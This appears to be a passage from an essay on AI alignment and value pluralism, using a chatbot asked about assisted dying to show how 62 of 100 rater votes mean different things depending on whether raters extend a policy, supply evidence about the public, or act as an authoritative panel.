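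Leibo and colleagues also largely reject the distinction between facts and opinions, because standards of evidence differ between cultures. This goes too far for a developer, since a wrong drug dose is dangerous whatever a patient's community counts as evidence. But they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and much of the sorting described earlier needs only that distinction.

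Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that AI should follow humanity's combined preferences, but they still want people to agree on the norms that suit each system's role. They describe a good assistant as one that admits it may not know what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know which of two hard choices is better, and respects other people's values. People who disagree about abortion might well agree on this description. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that different kinds of AI systems may need different principles. But such norms introduce new vague terms. People can agree that an assistant should respect others and still disagree about what respect requires.

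### A request for a view on assisted dying

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill people die? What do you think?" The model could argue for one side, present the best case for each and leave the verdict to the user, or decline to answer. The developer asks 100 people to choose. The balanced answer gets 62 votes, the answer with a verdict 25, and the refusal 13. What this result means depends on the raters' role:

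| Role | Question to the raters | What 62 votes out of 100 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which answer best fits our policy?" | Many raters have misunderstood the policy |
| Evidence about the public | "Which answer do you prefer?" | Roughly 52% to 72% of the public prefer the balanced answer |
| Authority | "Which kind of answer should the model give?" | The panel has chosen the balanced answer |

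If the raters are extending a policy against giving opinions on contested issues, the developer should explain the policy better and try again. If 97 of 100 then choose the balanced answer, the developer knows that its raters can apply the policy, but they might have agreed just as closely if the policy had been to endorse assisted dying.

If the developer wants evidence, it should start with the facts in the answer. Lawyers can check which countries allow assisted dying and with what safeguards, and specialists in end-of-life care can check what the answer says about pain relief. Lay raters can then show what the public will accept, provided that the developer looks at supporters and opponents of legalisation separately. If 70 of the 100 support legalisation and 30 oppose it, the 62 might be 48 of the supporters (69%) and 14 of the opponents (47%). More than half the opponents would want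 something else, and the developer should find out what.

The developer can't treat the 70 supporters as evidence that assisted dying is right, even if there is a right answer. Coyne would say that no independent standard settles the question. Someone who believes in moral truth could reply that a standard exists. But to use the raters' majority view as evidence of the right answer, the developer would need to know that raters are right about such questions more often than not. It can test doctors on cases with known outcomes, but it has no comparable test for moral judgement.

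To give raters authority, the developer would select the panel at random and promise beforehand to follow its decision. A random panel of 100 may include nobody who is dying, so it should hear from terminally ill people, from disabled people who fear pressure to end their lives, and from doctors on both sides. The panel would decide only how the model responds, not what the law should be. The majority of 62 would decide the response, and the developer would publish the reasons of the other 38.

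The panel's vote should not decide everything. A person who asks this question may be ill or thinking about suicide, and the developer should require the model to respond to signs of either, whatever the panel prefers. Panels in two countries might reach different decisions. The developer could follow both, but people in those countries would then get different kinds of answers.

A panel can't read every reply. Once the panel has chosen balanced answers, the developer can hire other raters to check thousands of replies against those answers. These raters apply the panel's standard instead of the company's, and the developer should expect them to agree with each other.
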